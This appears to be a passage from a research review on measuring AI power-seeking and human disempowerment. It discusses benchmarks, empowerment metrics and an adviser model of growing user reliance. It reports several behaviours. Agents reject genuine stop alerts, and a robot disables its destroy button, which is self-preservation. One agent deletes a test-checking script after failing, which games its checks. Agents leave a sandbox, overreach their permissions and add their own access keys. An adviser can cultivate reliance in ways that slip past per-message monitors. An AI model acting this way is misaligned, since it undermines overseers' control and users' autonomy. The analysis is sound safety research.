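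The games also show that realised information can fall far below capacity. When Song and colleagues stopped an agent from reasoning before it acted, its score on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although it still had the same moves. Adding boxes to the grid or discs to the tower also widened the gap between the agents' scores and the capacity. In these games a low score meant the agent was playing badly, but an agent that pursued a single goal efficiently could also score low.

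### Does the score track ability?

The next test used WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues compared four models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on four sites. On three of them (GitLab, Reddit and the administrator's side of a shop), the estimates correlated with the average discounted reward at 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, the customer's side of the shop, the relationship was flat. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already get around the shop well enough, and that their difficulty was reasoning about prices.

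With only four models per site, even a correlation of 0.9 is modest evidence. The reward is also discounted, so a success counts for less when it takes more steps. The Reddit results for the three OpenAI models show how much this discounting matters.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average steps when successful | Discounted reward | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 21.2 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
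| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 13.6 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The o3 agent completed the most tasks but had the lowest power estimate. For a safety estimate, an agent that reaches its goal in 20 steps is hardly less powerful than one that needs 14, though someone choosing an office assistant might reasonably prefer the faster GPT-4o.

Qwen's estimate on Reddit was too high given its poor performance, because it left the sandbox in about 40 percent of its runs, usually for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as irrelevant activity that inflates the score, which is correct if the goal is to measure ability at the task. But a safety auditor would want to know that an agent had left its sandbox, even if it had only confused the sandbox's copy of Reddit with the real site, as seems likely here.

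Invalid actions can raise the score too. In a customer-service test, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had estimates of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, and the models with higher estimates also earned higher rewards. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher estimates because they invented tool calls that produced many different error messages. Which error message appeared made no difference to anyone, as with the coloured lamps on the dam's control panel.

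When Song and colleagues pooled all four WebArena sites, EELMA's correlation with reward fell to 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, reached at most 0.16. EELMA therefore measures more than variety, though it is a poor basis for comparing agents that work in different environments.

### The login experiment

Song and colleagues then changed the shop's administrator site so that agents had to log in, using a username and password from another page whose address was in their instructions. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs.

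Valid entries averaged 0.365 bits and invalid ones −0.127. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to detect an agent taking over administrator rights, without anyone listing the dangerous actions in advance.

Mutual information is an average of KL divergences, so the score for one action estimates the KL divergence of its consequences from the agent's average consequences at that point. A true KL divergence can't be negative. Song and colleagues attribute the negative scores to limited samples and approximation error. Each classifier gives a lower bound on an amount of information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. The true average for invalid entries must be at least zero, so the estimate is at least 0.127 bits too low, which is about a third of the score for valid entries. If the error for valid entries is different, the gap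 between valid and invalid entries is also wrong.

This baseline would be a problem even with a perfect estimator. Suppose the right password always opens the panel and a wrong one never does. If the agent types the right password 10 percent of the time, each correct entry scores log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. At 50 percent the score is 1 bit, and at 99 percent it is about 0.01 bits, so an agent that reliably took over the panel would score close to zero.

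Being locked out also departs from the average, so at an even split in this example, a wrong password scores 1 bit too. The split in the experiment was nearly even, with 244 of 509 password entries valid, so it doesn't explain why invalid entries scored lower. They may have scored lower because an agent that fails can try again. If half of the agents that typed a wrong password got in later, the scores would be about 0.42 bits for a right entry and 0.21 for a wrong one.

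Valid usernames also had the highest average score, at 0.448 bits compared with 0.210 for valid passwords, even though a username alone doesn't grant access. We can't tell from these averages how many logins a monitor would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Access beyond what the task needs

Azarm and colleagues started from tasks instead, giving each model ten in a row on the same computer and in the same conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. They repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 across the seven models.

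Azarm and colleagues varied two additions to the model's instructions across conditions. One was a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. The other was a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Neither was an instruction to seek power. They chose tasks for which a modest solution was enough but extra power might look useful. In one task, the model has to make remote logins more secure, and it can also give itself a way back in by adding its own key to the administrator's account.

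Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each record of commands and stated reasons. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82 percent, and human annotators confirmed 40 of them. Azarm and colleagues corrected for the judge's mistakes with the formula

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

The judge's estimated specificity, the share of harmless cases it clears, is 0.996. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 1. The corrected rate is then (0.0182 + 0.996 − 1)/0.996, or 1.43 percent, which matches the 40 confirmed cases.

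The sensitivity figure is the weaker of the two. The annotators read 51 of the 2,749 unflagged cases and found none harmful, then read more with the same result, and assumed that the rest were harmless too. Based on the first 51 readings alone, nearly 6 percent of the unflagged cases, or more than 150, could have been harmful cases that the judge missed. The extra readings make that many misses less likely, but they can't justify a sensitivity of exactly 1.

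To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but their average power-seeking score was only 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for the same model without those instructions. The test shows that the judge detects power-seeking when a model follows explicit instructions to seek power, but it provides little evidence about subtle or hidden cases.

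The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 2 percent of tasks with neither addition and 1 percent with the threat alone. The rate rose with task length, from 1.0 percent when a model took five turns or fewer to 8.7 percent when it took 16 to 20. More opportunities alone probably don't explain this ninefold rise, since 18 turns are only four and a half times as many as four. Length still had an effect in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks, but the effect was clear only for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Azarm and colleagues think Gemini's may come from hallucination.

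*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) offers another possible reason for the rise. It reports that agents often switch to a more privileged tool after a temporary failure, even when a less privileged one would be enough. Longer tasks usually include more such failures.

### Refusals to stop

Azarm and colleagues' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but they scored refusals to stop separately, as resistance to goal modification. During some runs, they sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work, with a code it knew from its original instructions. The table compares the corrected rate of power-seeking with the average resistance score.

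| Model | Power-seeking | Resistance to goal modification (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 refused in about 16 of its 40 runs, or 40 percent. If we count each refusal as power-seeking, its rate across 400 tasks rises from 1.5 to about 5.5 percent, and at least 40 percent of its runs contain power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts. Assuming one alert per run, counting these rejections the same way would raise its rate per task from 1 percent to 7 or 8 percent, above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both the low totals and the ranking of the models therefore depend on leaving the refusals out.

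Reporting the totals without these cases would be misleading. The alerts were genuine and carried the agreed code, so the operator had lost a means of stopping the agent, whatever the reason. There is a case for leaving them out, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and an agent that obeyed every stranger who told it to stop would be easy to sabotage. Claude's stated reason was that someone had copied the code to impersonate the operator. GPT-5.2 responded with a request for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed.

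The judge also had to put each incident in a single category. After repeatedly failing a task, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that checked its work. The judge classified this as gaming the test and scored it zero for power-seeking, though removing a check is also a way to evade oversight.

### What does a task require?

Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about what a task requires affected their judge as well as the models. Early versions of the judge flagged too much, so the researchers revised its instructions until it was more lenient. The revised judge didn't flag unnecessary use of administrator rights if that was standard practice.

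Some cases remain hard to classify. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and began the next one on the list without being asked, sometimes guessing what it involved from the title. Azarm and colleagues think this was often hallucination rather than strategy, but it contributed to the highest rate in the study. When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate was below the 70 percent threshold, it went back and tried to repair earlier tasks to get above it, and openly gave that as its reason. The judge counted this as self-preservation, though an employer who had set the same threshold for a person might consider it diligence.

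An agent can stay within its permissions and still go far beyond its assignment, because companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which can change every hour (*Permitted but Unauthorized*, 2026). In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in areas that involve private data, and all of them retrieved more than the request called for. The specificity of the request predicted the excess better than any other factor they examined. In *FORTIS* (2026), some models treated a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that had it.

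### Later and higher rates

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and agents overreach much more in later benchmarks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, over 25,207 runs. Each task had a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut that the agent was not allowed to take. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already had, but it could also search a manager's mailbox for useful details. A fixed rule, rather than a judge, detected overreach by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of violations.

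The models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks overreached in 43 to 61 percent of runs. For 86 percent of the tasks Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so the overreach was usually avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 percent of its tasks but only 40 percent without overreaching. Ministral-3-14B, a much smaller model, completed 83 percent of its tasks, and 63 percent of its tasks without overreaching.

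These rates can't be compared directly with the 1.43 percent in SysAdmin. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Half of the trial runs came from Qwen3.6-35B, which later had the highest rate, perhaps partly because the selection favoured tasks on which it took shortcuts. In addition, most violations involved reading too much data. Reading a manager's email, for example, breaches privacy but needn't give the agent lasting control.

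Both benchmarks show that a low rate can come from doing little. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in 3 percent of Cao and colleagues' runs but completed only 27 percent of the tasks. In SysAdmin, Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero and usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns.

A test of power-seeking would be more useful if it predicted serious failures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 13 traits, including power-seeking. It grouped the traits into motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three group scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often, in 400 simulated cases, each model completed a harmful objective undetected. This supports the combined score, but not the power-seeking test by itself. The simulated cases were also built from the same traits that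 the paper had measured, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

In August 2026, Greenblatt and two colleagues from the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. The agents did so although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Low rates among single agents doing routine administration are therefore weak evidence about what large groups of agents will do under other conditions.

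### The same login under both measures

In the login experiment, the agent had to log in to do its work, and its instructions gave the address of the page with the password. By SysAdmin's standard, the login would not count as power-seeking because it was part of the minimum needed for the task. EELMA gave the login a high score, and would score a stolen password the same if it opened the same panel equally often. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't mean an agent is seeking power, and suggest using their estimate for preliminary screening.

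Screening would save the most work where nobody has written down what each task requires, because SysAdmin's method can't work there. A person or a second model could examine the flagged actions and decide which were necessary. But the screen would tend to miss actions an agent takes every time, because they hardly differ from the agent's own average. If an agent added its own key to every computer it managed, EELMA could give that step a score near zero, while a judge with a description of the task could flag it on the first computer.

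## A worked case: an adviser whose influence grows with use

Some safety researchers have proposed limiting a powerful AI to answering questions, so that it can't delete files or abuse administrator rights, and nothing happens unless a person acts on an answer. Oberman models what can happen to that safeguard when someone uses an adviser for a long time. His model is simple enough to work out total variation and capacity by hand. Both can be zero when the adviser is first used, even if it will later control most of what the person does.

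### How advice turns into influence

In each round, the adviser sends a message, which the person follows with probability ε. The probabilities of the next state are therefore a mixture:

P(next state) = (1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D

T₀ gives the probabilities when the person acts on their own, and D gives them when the person follows the message. The person ignores the adviser when ε is 0, and the adviser in effect acts through the person when ε is 1.

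The second equation describes how ε changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. If reliance never fades (δ = 0) and every message has an η of 0.1, ε rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches 0.65 after ten messages. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

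Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

Some evidence suggests that reliance grows like this, though slowly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. People's reported willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions every day.

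The style of the messages also seems to matter, as assumed in the model. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. People were more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from the AI, but flattery narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This effect appeared early and lasted.

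Both studies relied on what people said about themselves, but usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show a change in behaviour. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for new users), so they may have changed how they supervised it rather than simply deferring more.

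### One round under both measures

Suppose the person would choose A if left alone, and the adviser can recommend A or B. If it recommends A, the person does A. If it recommends B, the person does B with probability ε and A otherwise. The adviser can therefore raise the probability of B from 0 to ε, so its reachable total variation is ε.

Engineers call this kind of channel a Z-channel, because errors go in only one direction. A recommendation of B can end in A, but a recommendation of A never ends in B. *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) gives a formula for its capacity, which in this case becomes

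C = log₂[1 + ε(1 − ε)^((1 − ε)/ε)]

When ε is 0.5, for example, the adviser achieves the capacity by recommending B 40 percent of the time. The person then does B 20 percent of the time, so an observer starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the person's action. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to 0.40 bits, so the capacity is 0.32 bits. Oberman doesn't calculate capacities, so the capacity figures in the table and the rest of this section are new calculations from his model.

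| ε | Reachable total variation | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures rise together, but a capacity of 0.055 bits sounds negligible for an adviser that can change one decision in ten.

The two measures would give different results if the adviser could only say "B", but Oberman assumes that it can recommend anything the person might do. He considers this realistic for a language model, which can write almost any text. Under this assumption, a higher ε never reduces what the adviser can bring about, so no monotone measure of its power can fall as ε rises.

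### Why checking each message fails

A safety team might try to limit how far any single message can move the person's behaviour. In the protocol Oberman examines, the limit is the current value of ε. Every message stays within this limit, because a person who follows advice with probability ε can't be moved further. The limit also rises with reliance, from one decision in ten when ε is 0.1 to six in ten when ε is 0.6.

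A fixed limit of 0.1 would be better. It would block a recommendation of B once ε passed 0.1, as long as the team kept measuring ε. But it wouldn't stop reliance from growing. Suppose the person is about to choose A, and the adviser replies that A is a brilliant choice and that they should always feel free to ask. The message doesn't change the decision, so its total variation is 0, but it may still raise ε. The adviser could send hundreds of such messages without failing a check, then use any influence it had gained if the checks ever stopped.

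Measuring ε only at the start is no safer, because the conversations change it. Oberman proves that for any starting value below 1 and any limit short of total loss, a sufficiently patient adviser will eventually push the person's loss past the limit.

### Would capacity over many rounds do better?

Suppose ε starts at 0, reliance doesn't fade, and each message can recommend either A or B while also building reliance with η = 0.1. The capacity is 0 bits in the first round but 2.2 bits over ten rounds. This total is the sum of the ten one-round capacities as ε grows. The adviser loses nothing by building reliance every time, because an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less by recommending A more often.

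So capacity over many rounds does reveal the danger. But the total doesn't show that influence is growing, since an adviser with a constant ε of about 0.37 would also have 2.2 bits over ten rounds. We could tell the two apart by comparing horizons. Going from five rounds to ten quadruples the growing adviser's capacity, from 0.53 bits to 2.2, but only doubles the constant adviser's.

Total variation improves in the same way if we let ε change. If the growing adviser always recommends B, the person does B in about 35 percent of the first ten rounds on average, and never in the first round. The improvement therefore comes from including the growth of reliance, and a safety team could use either measure.

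If reliance never fades, the average capacity per round over a very long horizon approaches 1 bit for any positive η, so an adviser that takes over within a week scores the same as one that takes a century. For more complicated relationships, it may be impossible to compute even a rough long-run figure. Elkouss and Pérez-García (2016) prove in *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* that no general method can find the capacity to within 0.2 for channels with only six bits of memory.

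Capacity is also harder to interpret for one person. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, it describes how much information a channel can carry over many repeated uses. But a relationship that changes someone's habits can't be restarted with the same person.

### When building reliance pays

Capacity measures what the adviser could do, but Oberman also asks what it would do if it tried to maximise approval. In each round it can answer as helpfully as possible or send a message that cultivates reliance. That message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by c in the current round. But a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher, which adds αε to approval in every round.

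One cultivating message raises ε by η(1 − ε). If reliance doesn't fade and the relationship has no end, the message pays for itself when

αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

where γ is the adviser's discount factor. If ε starts at 0, this is true when γ is above c/(αη + c). If reliance fades, the threshold becomes c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold for γ is about 0.909. When γ is 0.95, the first cultivating message gains the adviser 0.19 in later approval, against a loss of 0.1. The best strategy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 0.47, and then only answer. If γ were 0.99, the adviser would cultivate until ε reached about 0.90.

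The theorems about POWER needed an assumption about how likely different goals are. Here, a single ordinary goal is enough to make gaining influence worthwhile, assuming that reliance raises approval.

Suppose the relationship starts afresh after a fixed number of rounds. In a 15-round session, the first message can affect 14 later rounds and yields 0.097, just less than its cost. In a 16-round session, it yields 0.102. The adviser therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions.

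The step from 15 to 16 rounds does little harm by itself. In a 16-round session, only one cultivating message is worth sending, so ε reaches just 0.01. In a 30-round session, the adviser cultivates for 12 rounds and ε reaches 0.11. The exact cutoff depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real assistant. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, cultivating would be worthwhile in sessions as short as three rounds.

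Cultivation could be worthwhile in even shorter sessions if people liked the cultivating messages at least as much as the helpful ones, because there would then be no loss to make up. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. However, the share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values because of the AI, often with regret. They also used a standard model of human preferences to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of such answers much. The evidence on whether training on approval would encourage this behaviour is therefore mixed.

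### What the person can still guarantee

Written as a formula, the value that the person can guarantee themselves is:

W = max over the person's plans of min over the adviser's messages of V

Here V is the value the person gets. Suppose A is worth 1 to them in each round and B is worth 0. Their best plan is to intend A every round, and the worst adviser always recommends B. They then do A with probability 1 − ε, so their guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε.

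If the adviser instead always recommends what the person was going to do, the realised divergence and the realised information are both 0. But if ε is 0.4, the guaranteed value has still fallen from 1 to 0.6, the adviser's reachable total variation is 0.4, and its capacity is about 0.25 bits.

Whether the person has lost anything is partly a philosophical question. Oberman follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who regards people as unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering unless it distorts people's beliefs or leads to judgements or actions that conflict with their values. By their standard, this person has lost nothing so far.

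Oberman's disempowerment index also gives this adviser a score of 0. The index compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can expect now, and it has three parts:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

Displacement is the value lost because the person's situation has become worse. The lost guarantee is the further value they can no longer secure from that situation. The benevolence credit is how much better the actual adviser is than the worst one. In this example, the index per round is 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so reporting only the total would omit the lost guarantee of 0.4.

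### What a cap and a reset can do

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. A hospital could do this by letting doctors consult an AI on only one case in ten. The cap limits how much of the guarantee is lost with any adviser, including one that doesn't care about approval.

Oberman's general limit on the loss is ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the cap. With a γ of 0.95, a cap of 0.05 gives a limit of 20, which guarantees nothing because the greatest possible total value is also 20. A cap of 0.01 gives a limit of 4. In some situations, the largest possible loss is much smaller than this limit. In the choice between A and B, with a cap of 0.05, the person loses at most 5 percent of their value.

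But a cap doesn't limit displacement. Suppose someone has savings that they can lose only once, and the adviser recommends a ruinous investment in every round. With a cap of 0.01, they have a 63 percent chance of losing their savings within 100 rounds. Measured from the first day, the expected loss is only about 16 percent of the total value, because discounting gives late losses little weight. The index at round 100 is much higher because it covers the person's whole remaining future.

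A reset returns ε to a low level after every session. If sessions are short enough, an adviser that maximises approval has no reason to build reliance. But an adviser with another aim could still do so. By the end of a 15-round session, it could raise ε to 0.13 with an η of 0.01, or to 0.77 with an η of 0.1. Within a single session, it could also do damage that the next reset wouldn't undo.

Erasing the assistant's memory doesn't erase the user's habits. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people became more willing to take a chatbot's advice even when it remembered nothing from earlier days, and remembering past conversations didn't make their willingness rise significantly faster. If reliance mostly builds up in the person, ending sessions after 15 rounds wouldn't have the effect that the reset has in the model.

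Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice as much as bad advice, and a reset removes memory that may be useful. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap may themselves rely on AI, so the cap might not stay fixed across a whole society.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses a single number for how much a person relies on the adviser, whatever the topic. Someone might follow half of its suggestions for dinner but none about surgery. If they resist most when the stakes are high, the average could greatly overstate what a hostile adviser could make them do.

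People can also draw conclusions from advice without obeying it. A driver told to take an unusual turn may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman excludes this kind of response, but he notes that a person who could respond this way would never have a lower guarantee than the person in his model. His upper limits on loss therefore still hold for such a person, though they may be higher than necessary.

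Reliance in the model doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, although *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that a few visible mistakes can sharply reduce people's trust. An adviser that kept recommending B might therefore soon lose its influence. But this protection may be weak in everyday use. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that regular users kept returning to unreliable AI systems because they felt that the gain in agency outweighed the errors.

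The model also assumes that the person's preferences and unaided abilities don't change. An adviser that gradually persuaded someone to prefer B could get them to choose it even when ε is 0, and neither a cap on ε nor a reset would prevent that.

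## What the measures say about the power people keep

In Oberman's adviser model, a person can lose much of what they could once guarantee themselves while the adviser's actual influence on them stays at zero. Applying capacity or divergence to the person instead of the AI could also miss this loss, because neither measure depends on which outcomes the person cares about. People usually care about only a few of the outcomes they can affect, so someone might still be able to bring about many distinguishable outcomes, or move the world far from its baseline, even after losing control over those few.

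### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start with a list of N goals that a person might have. For each goal, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. They then define goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the person's goal and the events that follow. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. Their main result, from November 2026, puts four quantities in order:

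floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by the person's actions ≤ empowerment

To get the floor, suppose an observer sees which goal came about and guesses that the person wanted it. If no outcome satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Let a be the person's average chance of success, and suppose all N goals are equally likely. Fano's inequality then gives

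floor = log₂ N − h(1 − a) − (1 − a) log₂(N − 1)

where h(q) is again the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The floor is 0 if a is no higher than 1/N, the success rate of a random guess. With four goals, it is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits if they succeed 90 percent of the time, and only 0.21 bits if they succeed half the time.

The next inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does. The last one holds because realised information can't exceed the closed-loop capacity. A person who can reliably attain many different goals must therefore have high empowerment. The reverse isn't true, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each way it can fail.

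### Useless switches and swapped buttons

In the first counterexample, a person has three steps to bring about one of four outcomes they might want, and a robot decides which controls work. The robot could block all four outcomes but connect a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. At each step the person could then flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, for an empowerment of 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot could disconnect the board and let the person bring about any one of the four outcomes. The person could do so at the first, second or third step, or not at all, so there are 13 possible histories, for an empowerment of 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would connect the board and block the four outcomes.

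In the second counterexample, a person has two goals and a button for each. Each button works 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, the person never gets what they want. But an observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the result which goal the person had, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

The table adds the empowerment of a person who presses one of the two buttons once, and the reachable total variation from a baseline in which the person does nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't calculate either quantity.

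| Situation | Chance of attaining a goal | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Help with four goals | 1 | 2 | 3.70 | 1 |
| Two buttons, wired correctly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two buttons, wires swapped | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Total variation does no better than empowerment. It scores the useless switches the same as real help, and it doesn't change when the wires are swapped.

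Using empowerment as the measure is partly justified in the second case, because a person who found out about the swap could press the other button and succeed 90 percent of the time. They still have an ability that they don't know how to use. If the wiring changed at random before every press, they couldn't learn it, and their empowerment would fall to 0. The useless board is a more serious problem, because learning wouldn't help.

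### How often do the scores agree?

Both counterexamples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 percent of the worlds. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8 percent of them. A random choice among 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare 57.8 percent to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor also ranked above about 96 percent of states for goal revelation.

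However, these worlds had no useless switches or swapped wires. Real environments have many outcomes that nobody cares about, so agreement there could be much lower.

### Monitoring people's power from logs

The floor depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, and logs don't record that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two averages that logs can supply. Let p be the share of sessions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and let q be the average share of all the goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Then

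goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The right side is a KL divergence, with success by chance as the baseline. Suppose a list has eight goals and an average session satisfies two of them, so q is 0.25. If people attain their own goal in 80 percent of sessions, the floor is 0.96 bits. If that rate falls to 50 percent, the floor is 0.21 bits, and at 25 percent it is 0.

But if a system blocked every goal that people pursued while still satisfying two others, the floor would rise again, to 0.42 bits. An auditor would have to check that p is above q before treating a high floor as a good sign, and would need to know what each person was trying to do, which most logs don't record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor only for monitoring, since training a system to raise it would corrupt the measurement.

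### A metric based on goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power directly by the goals they could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The sum runs over a wide range of possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which one the person has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than uncertain success, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50 percent chance of attaining each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

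The probabilities allow for human mistakes, which empowerment leaves out. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With 20 options, they get what they want 27 percent of the time, so their power is 0.54 bits, although their empowerment is 4.32 bits. With six options, they succeed 58 percent of the time, and their power reaches its maximum of 1.03 bits. A robot maximising this metric would offer six options, while one maximising empowerment would offer as many as it could.

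Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, asking them to confirm it once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers C slightly because of the delay.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

where a higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the total is 0. If a robot takes away one person's only choice and raises the other's power to 10 bits, the total falls to about −0.001. No gain for the second person, however large, could make up for the first one's loss.

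In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a similar metric in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a person and the place they wanted to reach, and the robot had no information about where that was. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. The result is encouraging, but the world had only one person and one obstacle.

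### Side effects of maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a robot might behave in unwelcome ways. In a small model they analyse, the robot can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gives people. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if people are likely to press either button too often or if its help is worth too much to them.

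They expect other side effects but don't prove them. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that made everyone more likely to achieve their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if it did research and shared the results, some findings might be useful only to the robot because people couldn't understand them.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power according to the metric. This is a weak defence of disabling the destroy button. People would most need that button if the metric or the robot's model of the world were wrong, and then the robot's calculation of what they would lose could be wrong too.

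### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Most experiments have used empowerment or an approximation of it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for assistants that don't know what a person wants. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, and treated every cell as a possible goal, succeeded in 50 percent of trials. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for an assistant that only had to choose between the right goal and one other.

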